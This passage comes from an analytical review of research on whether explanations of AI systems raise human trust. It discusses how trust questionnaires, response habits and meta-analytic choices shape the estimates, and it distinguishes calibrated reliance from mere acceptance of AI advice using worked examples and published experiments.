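People may instead take the presence of an explanation as a signal that the system is competent, or that its makers have nothing to hide, without studying the reasons it gives. This would explain why empty explanations worked in the nutrition app. It could also explain why disappointed learners responded well to a message that presented the grading procedure as a correction for bias.

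Signals of good faith do not seem to be enough to raise trust. Yu's extra page made almost no difference to how benevolent or honest the career advisor seemed, and random highlights did not raise trust in the tweet classifiers. The signal may work only when people cannot easily tell that an explanation is poor, or have no reason to look closely. A large experiment would count against this narrower claim if empty explanations that were hard to check raised trust no more than giving no explanation.

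Transparency can also lower trust by exposing flaws. If this explanation is right, trust should fall most when the revealed information is unfavourable, and revealing the workings of a sound system should not lower it. The results for the tweet classifiers fit this only partly. Faithful highlights went with lower trust in the most accurate classifier, which had very few errors to expose. The highlights may have exposed reasons that looked wrong to a human reader even though they led to the right label. The warning about sensor glare also fits poorly, because it revealed a real flaw without a detectable loss of trust. Perhaps a flaw lowers trust less when people hear about it early and also learn that the system can deal with it safely.

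Overload may explain Kizilcec's result with raw grades, since learners who saw them reported understanding the grading less well than those who read only about the procedure. But the raw grades also drew attention back to a disappointing result and showed how much the graders disagreed. A researcher could separate these explanations by giving another group the same amount of neutral information. Yu suggests this kind of control for disclosure, such as a page on the history of career assessment. If neutral text left trust unchanged while the raw grades lowered it, the cause would be the content of the grades rather than the amount of information. Overload would also be an unlikely cause if people who saw the most information trusted the system less but scored just as well on a test of understanding.

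These mechanisms can act at the same time and move trust in opposite directions. A bar chart of reasons might reassure a manager who glances at it, reveal a mistake to another who reads it closely and confuse a third. A study may therefore find no average effect on trust because several real effects cancel out.

### What one average means when the sign changes

This section reports effects as standardized mean differences, the same scale as the meta-analyses. The values are approximate, and several have margins of error above half a standard deviation because the groups were small.

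| Experiment | Comparison | d |
|---|---|---|
| Kizilcec, disappointed learners | Procedure explained, against grade only | .6 |
| Kizilcec, disappointed learners | Raw grades added, against procedure only | −.8 |
| Kizilcec, other learners | Procedure explained, against grade only | −.6 |
| Eiband and colleagues | Empty explanation, against none | 1.9 |
| Eiband and colleagues | Real explanation, against empty | .7 |
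| Papenmeier and colleagues, 97% accuracy | Faithful highlights, against none | −.7 |
| Papenmeier and colleagues, 76% accuracy | Faithful highlights, against none | .0 |
| Papenmeier and colleagues, 76% accuracy | Random highlights, against none | −.8 |
| Driving simulator, just after the malfunction | Warning, against no warning | .6 |
| Driving simulator, end of the drive | Warning, against no warning | −.1 |
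| Yu, perceived ability | Disclosure, against none | .1 |

A meta-analyst has to choose among comparisons like these, and the choice can reverse the sign of a single study's effect. In the experiment with tweets, the six comparisons of highlights with no highlights average about −.4, while the three comparisons of faithful with random highlights average about +.2. Both averages come from the same 286 people, and either is a reasonable measure of how explanations affect trust.

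The average across studies also depends on what researchers chose to reveal. Suppose favourable information about a system always raises trust by .60 and unfavourable information always lowers it by .20. If three-quarters of the published experiments reveal something favourable, the pooled effect is .75 × .60 − .25 × .20 = .40. If only half do, it is .20. Users respond to each kind of information in the same way in both cases, and no system in either set has an effect equal to the average.

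An average of .40 could also arise if transparency raised trust modestly in almost every study. To distinguish the two possibilities, analysts would have to group studies by what people learned about the system and whether it was favorable. Neither Yu nor Atf and Lewis group their results this way. A designer who knows whether an explanation will mostly reveal sound reasoning or mistakes therefore has information about its likely effect on trust that the published averages leave out.

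## How questionnaires shape the estimate

Most of the effects in the syntheses come from questionnaires. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 89 per cent of publications on trust in AI measure it this way. The pooled averages therefore depend on which questions researchers ask, who answers them and when. Some of these choices can produce a link between transparency and trust even if explanations don't make people more willing to depend on the system.

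### The main questionnaires

The most widely used questionnaire comes from research for the US Air Force in the 1990s. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998), in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, wanted to base the questionnaire on how people understand the word "trust" rather than on a theory. They asked 120 people how closely 96 words were related to trust or distrust. They then took the 30 most closely related words and had 30 people rate how similar each pair was. They wrote 12 statements based on the groups of similar words. Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven include "I am confident in the system", "The system is dependable" and "I am familiar with the system". People rate each statement on a 7-point scale from "not at all" to "extremely".

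Körber's 2019 questionnaire has 19 items. *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) lists them all in the HRI Scale Database, an online catalogue of scales for research on human-robot interaction. Some items are plainly about trust, such as "I trust the system" and "I can rely on the system". Others are about how well the system works, whether its developers are trustworthy, whether the person has used similar systems, and whether they could tell what was going on. Körber defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to the system's actions, but the database's reviewers judged that the items do not capture this.

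Hoffman and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, assembled a trust scale for explainable AI from items in earlier questionnaires. The version in *Features of Explainability* (2022) has eight items, including "I am confident in the app. I feel that it works well", "The outputs of the app are very predictable" and "I like using the system for decision making". Hoffman and colleagues measured understanding separately, in their Explanation Satisfaction Scale, with items such as "From the explanation, I understand how the app works".

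Many researchers measure trust with a single question, such as "To what extent do you trust this AI?" It takes seconds to answer and is only about trust. But each person decides what "trust" means, and with only one answer per person, researchers cannot check whether someone answers questions about trust consistently.

### Testing the questionnaires

The Jian scale is popular, but its development was unusual. Participants rated words, but the finished questionnaire consists of statements. The database's reviewers could not tell whether Jian and colleagues ever tested those statements.

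Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposites because words' average ratings for trust and for distrust correlated at about −.95. That correlation is across words, not people. People see a word they associate strongly with trust, such as "honesty", as the reverse of distrust, but someone who trusts a particular system more will not necessarily distrust it less. For example, a person may trust a chatbot to write poems and distrust the references it gives.

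Scharowski and colleagues tested the scale on AI with 1,485 people. Each person watched two videos, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. The AI worked well in one video and failed in the other, for example by stating that 50 is bigger than 5,000. Trust and distrust scores correlated at −.70, much weaker than the −.95 for words. Much of the −.70 correlation comes from the contrast between AI that worked well and AI that failed. Among people who watched the same video, the published averages and standard deviations imply a correlation of about −.46.

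A model with a single dimension from distrust to trust fitted these answers poorly. A model with two dimensions fitted better, though it still did not meet one of the usual thresholds for good fit. Scharowski and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report trust and distrust separately. They acknowledge that mixing positively and negatively worded items can by itself produce two dimensions if people misread the negative ones.

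*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) also reports two dimensions but supports using all 12 items as one score because people answer them very consistently. This consistency does not show that the items measure a single dimension, since two strongly related dimensions would produce it too. The choice of score affects meta-analyses. If an explanation makes people less suspicious but no more confident, a researcher who averages all 12 items will report higher trust, while one who averages only the seven positive items will report no change.

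The same paper introduces a short form with three of the 12 items, covering whether people trust the AI, feel confident in it and find it reliable. In an online study with written descriptions of an AI assistant, the short form predicted people's intention to follow the assistant's recommendations nearly as well as the full scale did (standardized coefficients of .75 and .83, respectively). Because no one in the study used the assistant, the result applies to stated intentions, not actual reliance.

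Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’*, found that the original Jian scale is skewed towards positive ratings and that researchers had used it unaltered in at least 100 reports. If the bias adds half a point to everyone's score, it doesn't affect correlations or differences between groups. But it would mislead anyone who takes an average of 5 out of 7 as a sign that people trust a system. It could also hide the effect of an explanation if most people already choose answers near the top of the scale.

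Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications modify the questionnaires they use, often by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which examines how researchers use the Jian scale, warns that such changes can easily make a validated questionnaire invalid. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) adapted a German version so that "The system provides security" became "The explanation provides security", though a technical error kept that item out of the study. A person can find an explanation trustworthy because it shows that the system is poor. If all the items refer to the explanation, a high score may therefore go with low trust in the AI.

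Even unaltered questionnaires may not measure the same thing. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (2024) compares the Jian scale with one that Chancey and colleagues adapted from an older questionnaire by Madsen and Gregor, and reports that the two scales measure different constructs. A meta-analyst who averages results from both scales is therefore combining two outcomes under the name "trust".

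Razin and Feigh tried to reconcile these differences in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model* (2023), a meta-analysis of trust questionnaires. They matched terms across the best-validated scales, pooled regression models from experiments that had used scales with several dimensions, and proposed a common model of trust. Their work can help researchers choose comparable scales in future, but it cannot supply data on questions that past researchers didn't ask.

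### Questions about understanding inside a trust score

Suppose a self-driving car displays a message saying why it has just braked. A passenger may agree more strongly with the item "I was able to understand why things happened" in Körber's questionnaire but be no more willing to let the car drive her home. If the researcher averages all the items, the passenger's trust score still rises.

Four of Körber's 19 items are about understanding or predicting the system. These are the item about why things happened and three others about whether the system's state was clear, whether the system reacted unpredictably, and whether it was hard to tell what it would do next. If the message improves each of these four answers by one point and changes nothing else, the average rises by 4/19, or .21 points. With a standard deviation of .8 points, that gives d = .26. For comparison, the average correlation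 Atf and Lewis found between explainability and trust is equivalent to d = .40.

The size of this problem depends on the questionnaire. The table gives the same calculation for other questionnaires, assuming for simplicity that they all have the same response scale and standard deviation.

| Questionnaire | Items | Items that an explanation could raise directly | Example | Resulting d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
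| Jian and colleagues | 12 | 1 | "I am familiar with the system" | .10 |
| Hoffman and colleagues | 8 | 1 | "The outputs of the app are very predictable" | .16 |
| Madsen and Gregor | 25 | 5 | "It is easy to follow what the system does" | .25 |
| Körber | 19 | 4 | "I was able to understand why things happened" | .26 |
| Single question | 1 | 0 | None | .00 |

Overlap is therefore a serious concern for Körber's questionnaire and Madsen and Gregor's, but a minor one for the Jian scale. Because the Jian scale is the most common, overlap is unlikely to explain most of the average link between transparency and trust. But Yu did not record which questionnaire each study used, so readers cannot check whether this holds for that meta-analysis.

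Questionnaires about robots can overlap with transparency more obviously. In a scale by Schaefer, who also led the 2016 meta-analysis of trust in automation, people estimate what percentage of the time a robot will "clearly communicate" or "provide appropriate information". If one robot explains itself and another does not, honest answers will differ even if people trust both robots equally. Hoffman and colleagues left communication items out of their own scale because those items duplicate questions about the explanation.

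Lee and See list the automation's process, meaning how it works, among the things on which people base their trust. A basis for trust is different from trust itself, so researchers have to measure understanding and trust separately to find out whether explanations raise trust by improving understanding. Some researchers would object that understanding belongs in a measure of trust, but including it makes the link between the two partly true by definition.

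The research behind the Jian scale also suggests that most people do not regard understanding as central to trust. Participants rated 96 words, including "understandability", which did not make the top ten for trust in automated systems. "Reliability", "loyalty" and "honor" were in the top five.

Some items can lower the trust score even when an explanation is useful. Hoffman and colleagues' scale includes the statement "I can count on it to be correct all the time". A person who learns from an explanation that an app is wrong in one case out of ten should disagree with that. Another item is about whether the app works very quickly, and an explanation that takes time to read could lower that rating. An unchanged total may therefore hide a rise in some answers and a fall in others. Results for each item, or at least each group of items, would show this.

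### When the same people rate transparency and trust

In many surveys, the same person rates both how transparent a system is and how much they trust it. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, and others give a system they like high marks for everything. Either tendency makes the two ratings correlate, even if transparency has nothing to do with trust.

A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose that each score is made up of the person's real opinion, a response habit that affects both scores, and random error:

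score = .8 × opinion + .4 × habit + error

If opinion and habit are unrelated and each has a variance of 1, squaring the two numbers gives their shares of the score's variance. Opinion accounts for .64, habit for .16, and error for the remaining .20. If people's real opinions about transparency and trust have a correlation of .25, the correlation between the scores is

.25 × .64 + .16 = .32.

Meta-analysts often correct a correlation like this for unreliable measurement. Reliability here is .80, because a response habit makes a person's answers consistent just as a real opinion does. The corrected correlation is .32/√(.80 × .80) = .40. The correction removes random error but not the effect of the habit, so it moves the estimate further from the true .25. Even if the two opinions were unrelated, the scores would still correlate at .16, or .20 after correction.

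The numbers in this example are illustrative, but habits of this strength would explain most of the gap between Yu's averages for correlational studies (.47) and experimental ones (.25). With only five correlational studies of transparency, the gap could also be due to chance.

Negatively worded items reduce the effect of a tendency to agree with any statement. On the Jian scale, agreeing with everything raises a person's score on seven items and lowers it on the five reverse-scored ones, so the average shifts by a sixth of what it would if all twelve items were positive. Researchers lose this protection if they follow Scharowski and colleagues' advice to score the seven trust items separately. Reversed items do not reduce the effect of a general liking for the system, because people who like it will reject the negative statements and accept the positive ones.

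Random assignment handles response habits much better, because the habits then add noise to the comparison without biasing it. Researchers who can only run a survey could have one group rate a system's transparency and another group rate how much they trust it. They would need several systems, because the correlation would be between systems rather than between people.

### When people answer, and what they think the study is about

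Hoffman and colleagues found that none of the scales they reviewed treats trust as something that develops. Researchers usually hand out the questionnaire once, after participants have finished their tasks, partly because stopping to answer a dozen questions interrupts the work and may change how participants do it. But a single rating at the end can miss earlier changes, such as the brief loss of trust among passengers in the driving simulator who had received no warning about sensor glare.

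Researchers can also measure trust too early. Hoffman and colleagues took many of their items from a scale by Cahour and Forzy, which assumes that people have used the system for some time. Hoffman and colleagues advise against asking such questions immediately after an explanation, when people haven't yet used the system or seen whether it is reliable, so their answers may mostly reflect how convincing the explanation sounded. They recommend asking a few items after individual trials and giving the full scale midway and at the end. The three-item version of the Jian scale would also make repeated measurement easier.

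Participants who read an explanation and then answer questions about trust may also guess that the researcher hopes the explanation will raise their trust. Suppose it changes nobody's real trust, but 30 per cent of those who see it add one point to their answer to be helpful. The group's average rises by .3 points, which gives d = .25 on a 7-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.2.

Participants are more likely to rate an explained system higher out of politeness when they rate it both with and without explanations, because the comparison makes the study's purpose obvious. This is less likely when each participant sees only one version and does not know that another exists. An empty explanation is a useful control because both groups then see an explanation and have the same reason to be polite about it. In Eiband and colleagues' experiment with a nutrition app, explanations that told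 people nothing produced most of the rise in trust. Politeness is one possible reason, but the experiment cannot separate it from a real change in attitude.

We do not know how much these problems affect the pooled averages. Yu recorded whether each study was online or offline and how it measured trust, but not when participants gave their ratings or whether they could guess the purpose. A meta-analyst could record both and compare the results.

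### Attitudes, intentions and behaviour

If a trust score reflects willingness to depend on a system, it should be related to what people intend to do and what they actually do. Yu pooled studies that measured at least two of the three in the same people.

| Relationship | Corrected correlation (ρ) | 95% confidence interval | 80% credibility interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust attitude and intention | .40 | .16 to .63 | −.19 to .98 |
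| Trust attitude and behaviour | .26 | .04 to .48 | −.09 to .61 |

Both correlations are positive, but attitudes account for only about 7 per cent of the variation in behaviour. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because Yu treated the measure of behaviour as perfectly reliable, and a record of whether someone followed advice on ten occasions contains some error. If its reliability were .60, the correlation would rise from .26 to .34 (.26/√.60).

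Patton and Wickens (2024) reached a similar conclusion about automation in *The relationship of trust and dependence*. They reviewed studies that related people's trust in a system to their dependence (here, the same as reliance) on it. The average correlation across people was quite low, so people who trust automation more do not necessarily rely on it more.

If transparency affected reliance only by raising trust, its correlation with reliance could be very small. Yu's average correlation between transparency and trust is .26, and multiplying it by the correlation between trust and reliance, also .26, gives about .07. In the automation studies that Sargent, Walters and Wickens pooled, transparency had a larger effect on reliance (.45). Either transparency also changes behaviour in other ways, or trust and reliance are more closely linked in those studies.

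Trust can influence what a person does even when the correlation between trust and behaviour across people is low. Suppose a navigation app improves, and one driver's trust rating rises from 3 to 4 while another's rises from 5 to 6. Both used to follow 60 per cent of its routes and now follow 80 per cent. Each driver relies on the app more as her trust rises, but at any one time the two rely on it equally despite their different ratings. People use rating scales differently, so changes within a person, or differences between randomly assigned groups, can be more informative than differences between individuals.

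### Do different measures give the same answer?

Yu also tested whether the link between trust and each antecedent depends on whether researchers measured trust as attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The formal tests showed no statistically significant differences. Yu still lists five antecedents with notable differences (performance, age, gender, conscientiousness and whether an AI or a human does the task), and transparency is not among them. These results do not establish that the choice of measure has no effect on the estimate for transparency.

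That conclusion would go too far, because the formal tests failed to detect even very large differences. When people compared AI with human performers of a task, the average correlation was .07 in the 14 studies that measured attitudes (confidence interval −.02 to .16) and .47 in the ten that measured behaviour (.30 to .65). The intervals do not overlap, and the difference of .40 is more than four times its implied standard error of about .09. The formal test still found no significant difference, so a nonsignificant result is weak evidence that a smaller difference is absent.

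Yu does not give separate averages for transparency by type of measure, so the size of any difference is unknown. The true correlations for transparency have a standard deviation of .20. If 50 of the effects came from measures of attitudes and ten from measures of behaviour, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of at least √(.20²/50 + .20²/10), or about .07, and would have to exceed about .14 to be significant. Transparency could then correlate at .27 with attitudes and .15 with behaviour without the difference being significant.

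Yu also found it hard to sort the measures into types because some questionnaires combine a belief, such as that an artificial agent seems "very reliable", with an intention to trust the agent when working with it. Putting such a questionnaire in either category makes the categories look more alike than they are.

Questionnaire scores and reliance could have the same average correlation with transparency and still be only weakly correlated with each other, so equal averages would not make them equivalent measures. Questionnaire scores might rise because people feel better informed, while reliance might rise because the display makes the system's advice more noticeable. The best comparison would come from experiments that measure attitude and behaviour in the same people and report the effect of transparency on each.

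### The case for asking people

A questionnaire whose scores are only weakly linked to behaviour is not necessarily faulty. If trust is an attitude, as Lee and See define it, a record of what people did does not measure trust. Scharowski and colleagues make this argument against studies that measure only reliance.

Behaviour also has many causes besides trust. Lee and See warn that researchers who treat behaviour as a measure of trust may mistake the effects of workload or self-confidence for trust. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) finds that when automation is always present, reliance depends on trust, the automation's accuracy, the difficulty of the task and the person's past experience with the automation. An explanation that takes effort to read could reduce reliance simply by adding to the workload.

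Questionnaire scores also depend strongly on how good a system is. In the online studies for *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, people read about an AI that performed well or badly, or that acted with high or low integrity. Scores on the Jian scale differed by 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations between the good and bad versions. If the scale measured only politeness or a habit of agreeing, the two groups would have scored about the same.

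However, these contrasts were much starker than those in most studies of transparency. A scale on which a good AI scores higher than a very bad one may still not distinguish a small rise in trust from a better understanding of the system. Researchers could test this by letting people learn how accurate a system is, then giving a random subset of them an explanation that contains no further evidence of the system's quality. If the explanation improves understanding and raises the trust score, but doesn't make people more willing to risk anything on the system's advice, the score probably reflects something other than trust.

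## Whether higher trust reflects better judgement or more acceptance

Even a perfect questionnaire would not show whether a rise in trust was deserved. An explanation may raise average trust by helping people tell when the system is right, or by making them more willing to accept whatever it produces.

### Two designs with the same average

Suppose an AI labels 100 X-rays as showing a fracture or no fracture, and 80 of its labels are right. Doctors who see only the labels follow 60 of the 80 right ones and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. Two teams then add explanations and get different results.

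| | No explanation | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right labels followed (of 80) | 60 | 72 | 62 |
| Wrong labels followed (of 20) | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| All labels followed | 70 | 78 | 78 |
| Correct decisions | 70 | 86 | 66 |

There are only two possible answers, so a doctor who rejects a wrong label ends up with the right answer, and one who rejects a right label ends up with the wrong one. If doctors follow R right labels and W wrong ones, then

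labels followed = R + W

correct decisions = R + (20 − W) = 20 + R − W

Acceptance depends on the sum of R and W, but accuracy depends on the difference between them, so a rise in acceptance from 70 to 78 doesn't show whether accuracy rose or fell. If trust ratings rise in step with how often doctors follow the AI, both designs would also raise trust by the same amount, and a meta-analyst would count them as equally successful.

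Counting correct decisions separates design A from design B, but the count can also rise without better judgement. Doctors who followed all 100 labels without looking at the X-rays would make 80 correct decisions, ten more than doctors who see no explanations. When an AI is more accurate than its users, almost anything that makes them accept more of its output, even an empty explanation, will improve their results.

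Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, point out this problem in an experiment by Lai and Tan on detecting deception. The AI was right 87 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for people working alone. Explanations and other information about the AI made people more willing to accept its predictions, whether right or wrong. Their decisions became more accurate because most of the predictions were right.

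### Measures that separate judgement from acceptance

Researchers who develop explanations usually hope they will help users judge which of an AI's predictions to trust. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an explanation that contradicts the AI's prediction, which could make a user sceptical of that particular prediction.

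The simplest test is to report separately how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. The gap between the two percentages shows how well people tell right advice from wrong. Without explanations, doctors follow 75 per cent of the right labels and 50 per cent of the wrong ones, a gap of 25 points. Under design A, they follow 90 per cent of the right labels and 30 per cent of the wrong ones, a gap of 60 points. Under design B, the percentages are 78 and 80, a gap of minus 2 points, so doctors follow wrong labels about as often as right ones.

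These percentages include many cases in which the doctor would have given the same answer without the AI. Schemmer and other colleagues later worked on relative measures of appropriate reliance, which leave those cases out. Participants first answer alone, then see the AI's advice and give a final answer. Relative AI reliance is the rate at which participants switch to the AI's answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the rate at which they keep their first answer when it was right and the AI was wrong.

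Suppose the doctors' first answers are right for 54 of the 80 X-rays that the AI labels correctly and for 16 of the 20 that it labels incorrectly. Suppose also that they never change an answer that matches the AI's. The AI can then lead them to correct 26 wrong answers and to change 16 right ones to wrong ones.

| | No explanation | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 6 of 26 (23%) | 18 of 26 (69%) | 8 of 26 (31%) |
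| Relative self-reliance | 10 of 16 (63%) | 14 of 16 (88%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |

Without explanations, the AI's advice leads the doctors to correct six mistakes and make six new ones, so they do no better than they would alone. With Design A, they correct more mistakes and make fewer new ones. With Design B, they correct slightly more mistakes but make many more new ones.

Trust ratings can also measure calibration if researchers vary the accuracy of the system. An explanation improves calibration if it widens the difference between people's trust in a good system and their trust in a bad one. In Papenmeier and colleagues' experiment with tweets, among people who saw no highlights, trust ratings were 1.0 point higher for the best classifier than for the worst. The difference was 0.8 with faithful highlights and 0.7 with random ones. So there is no sign that highlights made trust more sensitive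 to accuracy, although changes this small could be due to chance.

Researchers can also change an AI's accuracy partway through a session and ask people to rate their trust after each batch of cases. If accuracy drops from 90 to 60 per cent, trust should drop too, and a good explanation should make it drop sooner. These ratings can only show whether trust moves in the right direction, because no score on a 7-point scale corresponds to 80 per cent accuracy. To check whether the level of trust is right, researchers can ask people to estimate the AI's accuracy and compare the estimate with its actual accuracy.

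### Confidence scores and explanations

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy measured trust through behaviour. They asked 72 people recruited online to predict whether individuals in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each individual, such as age and occupation, and practised on 20 cases before predicting 40. They answered alone first, then received information from an AI and chose between their own answer and the AI's. A correct final answer earned them 5 cents and a wrong one cost them 2. The AI was right on 75 per cent of these cases, and participants answering alone were right on 65 per cent.

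Half of the participants also saw the AI's confidence, in the form "correct 8 times out of 10" for similar people. The researchers had checked that these figures were accurate. Participants who saw them chose the AI's answer more often overall, and almost all of the increase came when the AI was more than 80 per cent confident. When its confidence was below 60 per cent, they seemed to choose its answer slightly less often than participants who saw no figures. Those without the figures chose the AI's answer about equally often at every level of confidence.

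Trust was better calibrated, but people's final answers were not detectably more accurate. When the AI's confidence was high, people usually agreed with it already, so there was little to gain. When its confidence was low, the cases were hard for people too, and relying on their own answers was no better. Calibration can therefore improve without improving results if the same cases are hard for both people and the AI. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy expect calibration to matter more when people and the AI each have information that the other lacks.

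In a second experiment, nine new participants saw a bar chart of how much each fact had contributed to the AI's prediction. They chose the AI's answer about as often as people who saw only its prediction, and it made little difference whether the AI's confidence was high or low. Their accuracy was no better and, if anything, lower.

Nine people is a very small sample, even with 40 decisions each. The researchers also recruited them separately and compared them with groups from the first experiment, so people were not randomly assigned to see the charts. The way people read the charts is a plausible reason for the result. Someone who added up the bars could have worked out how confident the AI was, but Zhang, Liao and Bellamy suspect that most people only checked whether the main reasons looked sensible. In two of the AI's least certain predictions, the main reason for predicting a high income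 was the person's marital status. That reason was sensible, and it would often have appeared in the charts for confident predictions too.

### Explanations that argue for the AI's answer

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, ran a larger test with about 100 people in each group. In two tasks, participants judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative. In the third, they answered 20 questions from a preparation book for the US law school admission test. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. It got 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the law school questions right. Participants earned a bonus if they judged more than 90 per cent of the reviews correctly, so they could not earn it by always following the AI.

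One group worked alone, one saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and the others also saw explanations. For reviews, the explanations highlighted the words that most influenced the AI. For law school questions, they gave a short argument for the AI's answer.

In the beer task, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time. With the AI's answer and confidence score, they were right 89 per cent of the time, which was also better than the AI alone. Adding highlights explaining the AI's answer gave 88 per cent. Explanations did not significantly improve on confidence scores in the other two tasks either. This was a demanding test of explanations, because people without them could already use the confidence scores to judge when the AI might be wrong.

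Bansal and colleagues found that explaining the AI's answer tended to help people when the answer was right but, for beer reviews and law school questions, made them less accurate when it was wrong. This resembles design B, except that the gains and losses roughly cancelled out, so neither effect was visible in the averages.

The law school task is the closest of these to a conversation with a chatbot. The researchers had no automated method that could produce reasonable explanations for it, so one of them shortened the preparation book's explanations of the right answers and wrote matching arguments for the wrong ones. Participants read a concise argument in the same tone whatever the AI recommended. If readers cannot tell a sound argument from an unsound one, either kind will make them more likely to agree with the AI.

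The researchers also tried explaining the AI's second choice, which in the reviews meant using another colour to highlight the words that supported the opposite verdict. In a pilot study with 50 people per group, explaining only the AI's answer had increased reliance on wrong recommendations, and showing both sides weakened that effect. A review might open with praise and end with a complaint, and a person who saw only the praise highlighted could easily stop reading before the complaint. In the main study, though, showing both sides did not make people significantly more accurate overall than explaining one side. Showing the second side only when the AI was unsure did not significantly improve on one-sided explanations either, and neither did replacing the AI's highlights with phrases chosen by a researcher.

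### Making people think before they accept

Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested whether people would catch more of an AI's mistakes if the interface made them think first. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. They chose both ingredients from lists of about ten. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them by giving the estimated reduction in carbohydrates and similarity in flavour. For a quarter of the meals, it misidentified the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing the wrong ingredient.

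The analysis covers 199 people, most of whom used two versions of the system. In the simple versions, the suggestion and explanation appeared immediately, in one case with a warning when the AI was unsure. The other versions used "cognitive forcing functions", which made people click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer before it appeared. Some participants had no AI.

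| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Trust (1 to 5) | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |

When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion and explanation chose the right ingredient only 8 per cent of the time, far less often than people with no AI. Forcing functions reduced overreliance by 16 points but did not improve accuracy over all the meals. The figures imply that when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 72 per cent of the time with an immediate explanation and about 67 per cent with forcing functions. So forcing functions made people reject more good advice as well as more bad advice. The increase was larger for bad advice, which suggests that people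 also became somewhat better at telling the two apart.

Anyone choosing between these versions by trust alone would probably have picked the one that was worse for catching mistakes. The difference in trust across all participants was not statistically significant. But among those who said they enjoy demanding thinking, forcing functions reduced trust from 3.89 to 3.56 and overreliance from 77 to 57 per cent. Among all participants, those who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow its wrong suggestions, but not significantly more likely to follow its right ones.

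Buçinca and colleagues did not test suggestions without explanations, so their experiment cannot show whether explanations caused the overreliance. It does show that an explanation's effect can depend on when people see it. Relative measures of reliance require people to answer alone first, which was also one of the experiment's forcing functions, so these measures may describe people who are more careful than usual.

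### When explanations help people reject wrong advice

None of these experiments shows that adding an explanation to an AI's advice reduced overreliance, though explanations can do so in other circumstances. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy mention that explanations helped people discover a serious flaw in an image classifier, which relied on snow in the background to tell animals apart. They also cite a study by Cai and colleagues, in which people discovered more of an AI's limitations when they could compare a case with examples from other categories than when they saw only examples from the case's intended category.

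An explanation can only expose a mistake if it looks different when the AI is wrong. If an AI identifies an animal by the snow in the picture, the reason is obviously bad. But marital status is a sensible reason for predicting income, even when the prediction is wrong. The user also needs to know enough to recognize a bad reason. Radiologists, unlike most patients, can tell when a heatmap highlights the wrong part of a prostate scan. This may be why radiologists in one of the studies described earlier reported low trust in an AI whose heatmaps often did so.

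People also have to check the explanation. In the experiment with meals, the display listed the ingredients that the AI had recognized, so anyone who compared the list with the photograph could see that the main source of carbohydrates was missing. This required little expertise, but people still followed the AI in 64 per cent of these cases when the suggestion appeared immediately. Similarly, in Hunsicker and colleagues' experiment with job applicants, some charts plainly contradicted the applicant's CV, but people who saw charts stayed closer to the wrong scores than people who did not.

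*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, then its explanation. Their accuracy rose substantially, to 49.8 per cent, when they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8 per cent after the explanation. Their confidence increased over the three steps, but the explanation brought no matching gain in accuracy. The reported test statistics imply only about 27 participants, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the explanation. Everyone also saw the explanation after they had already decided what to do about the AI's answer.

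In the classification studies that Haag pooled, explanations improved accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations compared with AI advice alone (95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). In the subset of these studies with a low risk of bias, the improvement was 0.05 standard deviations and was not statistically significant.

### People who trust more and perform worse

Yu pooled the few available results on whether people who trust an AI more also perform better with it. The correlation was negative (ρ = −.38, 95 per cent confidence interval −.50 to −.26), which suggests that people with higher trust perform worse. The estimate comes from four effects in only two articles, with 1,218 participants in total. One article is the experiment with meals, and the other is by Leichtmann and colleagues (2023), who gave people a classification task and found that those who trusted the AI more were significantly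 more likely to misclassify items.

Yu calls the result surprising, sees in it a possible sign of overtrust, and advises caution because both articles concern people working with an AI that sometimes gives poor advice. The relationship between trust and performance depends heavily on how good the advice is. Suppose a person follows the AI in a share f of cases, chosen without regard to whether it is right, and otherwise uses their own judgement. If the AI is right with probability q and the person with probability p, then

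accuracy = f × q + (1 − f) × p

Each extra 10 percentage points of following changes accuracy by 10 × (q − p) points. In the X-ray example, q is .80 and p is .70, so doctors would gain 1 point of accuracy for every 10 extra points of following. If a researcher counts only the 20 X-rays that the AI got wrong, q is 0 and p is .80, so the same doctors would lose 8 points for every 10. The correlation between trust and performance would be positive in the first calculation and negative in the second, even though the doctors and the AI are the same.

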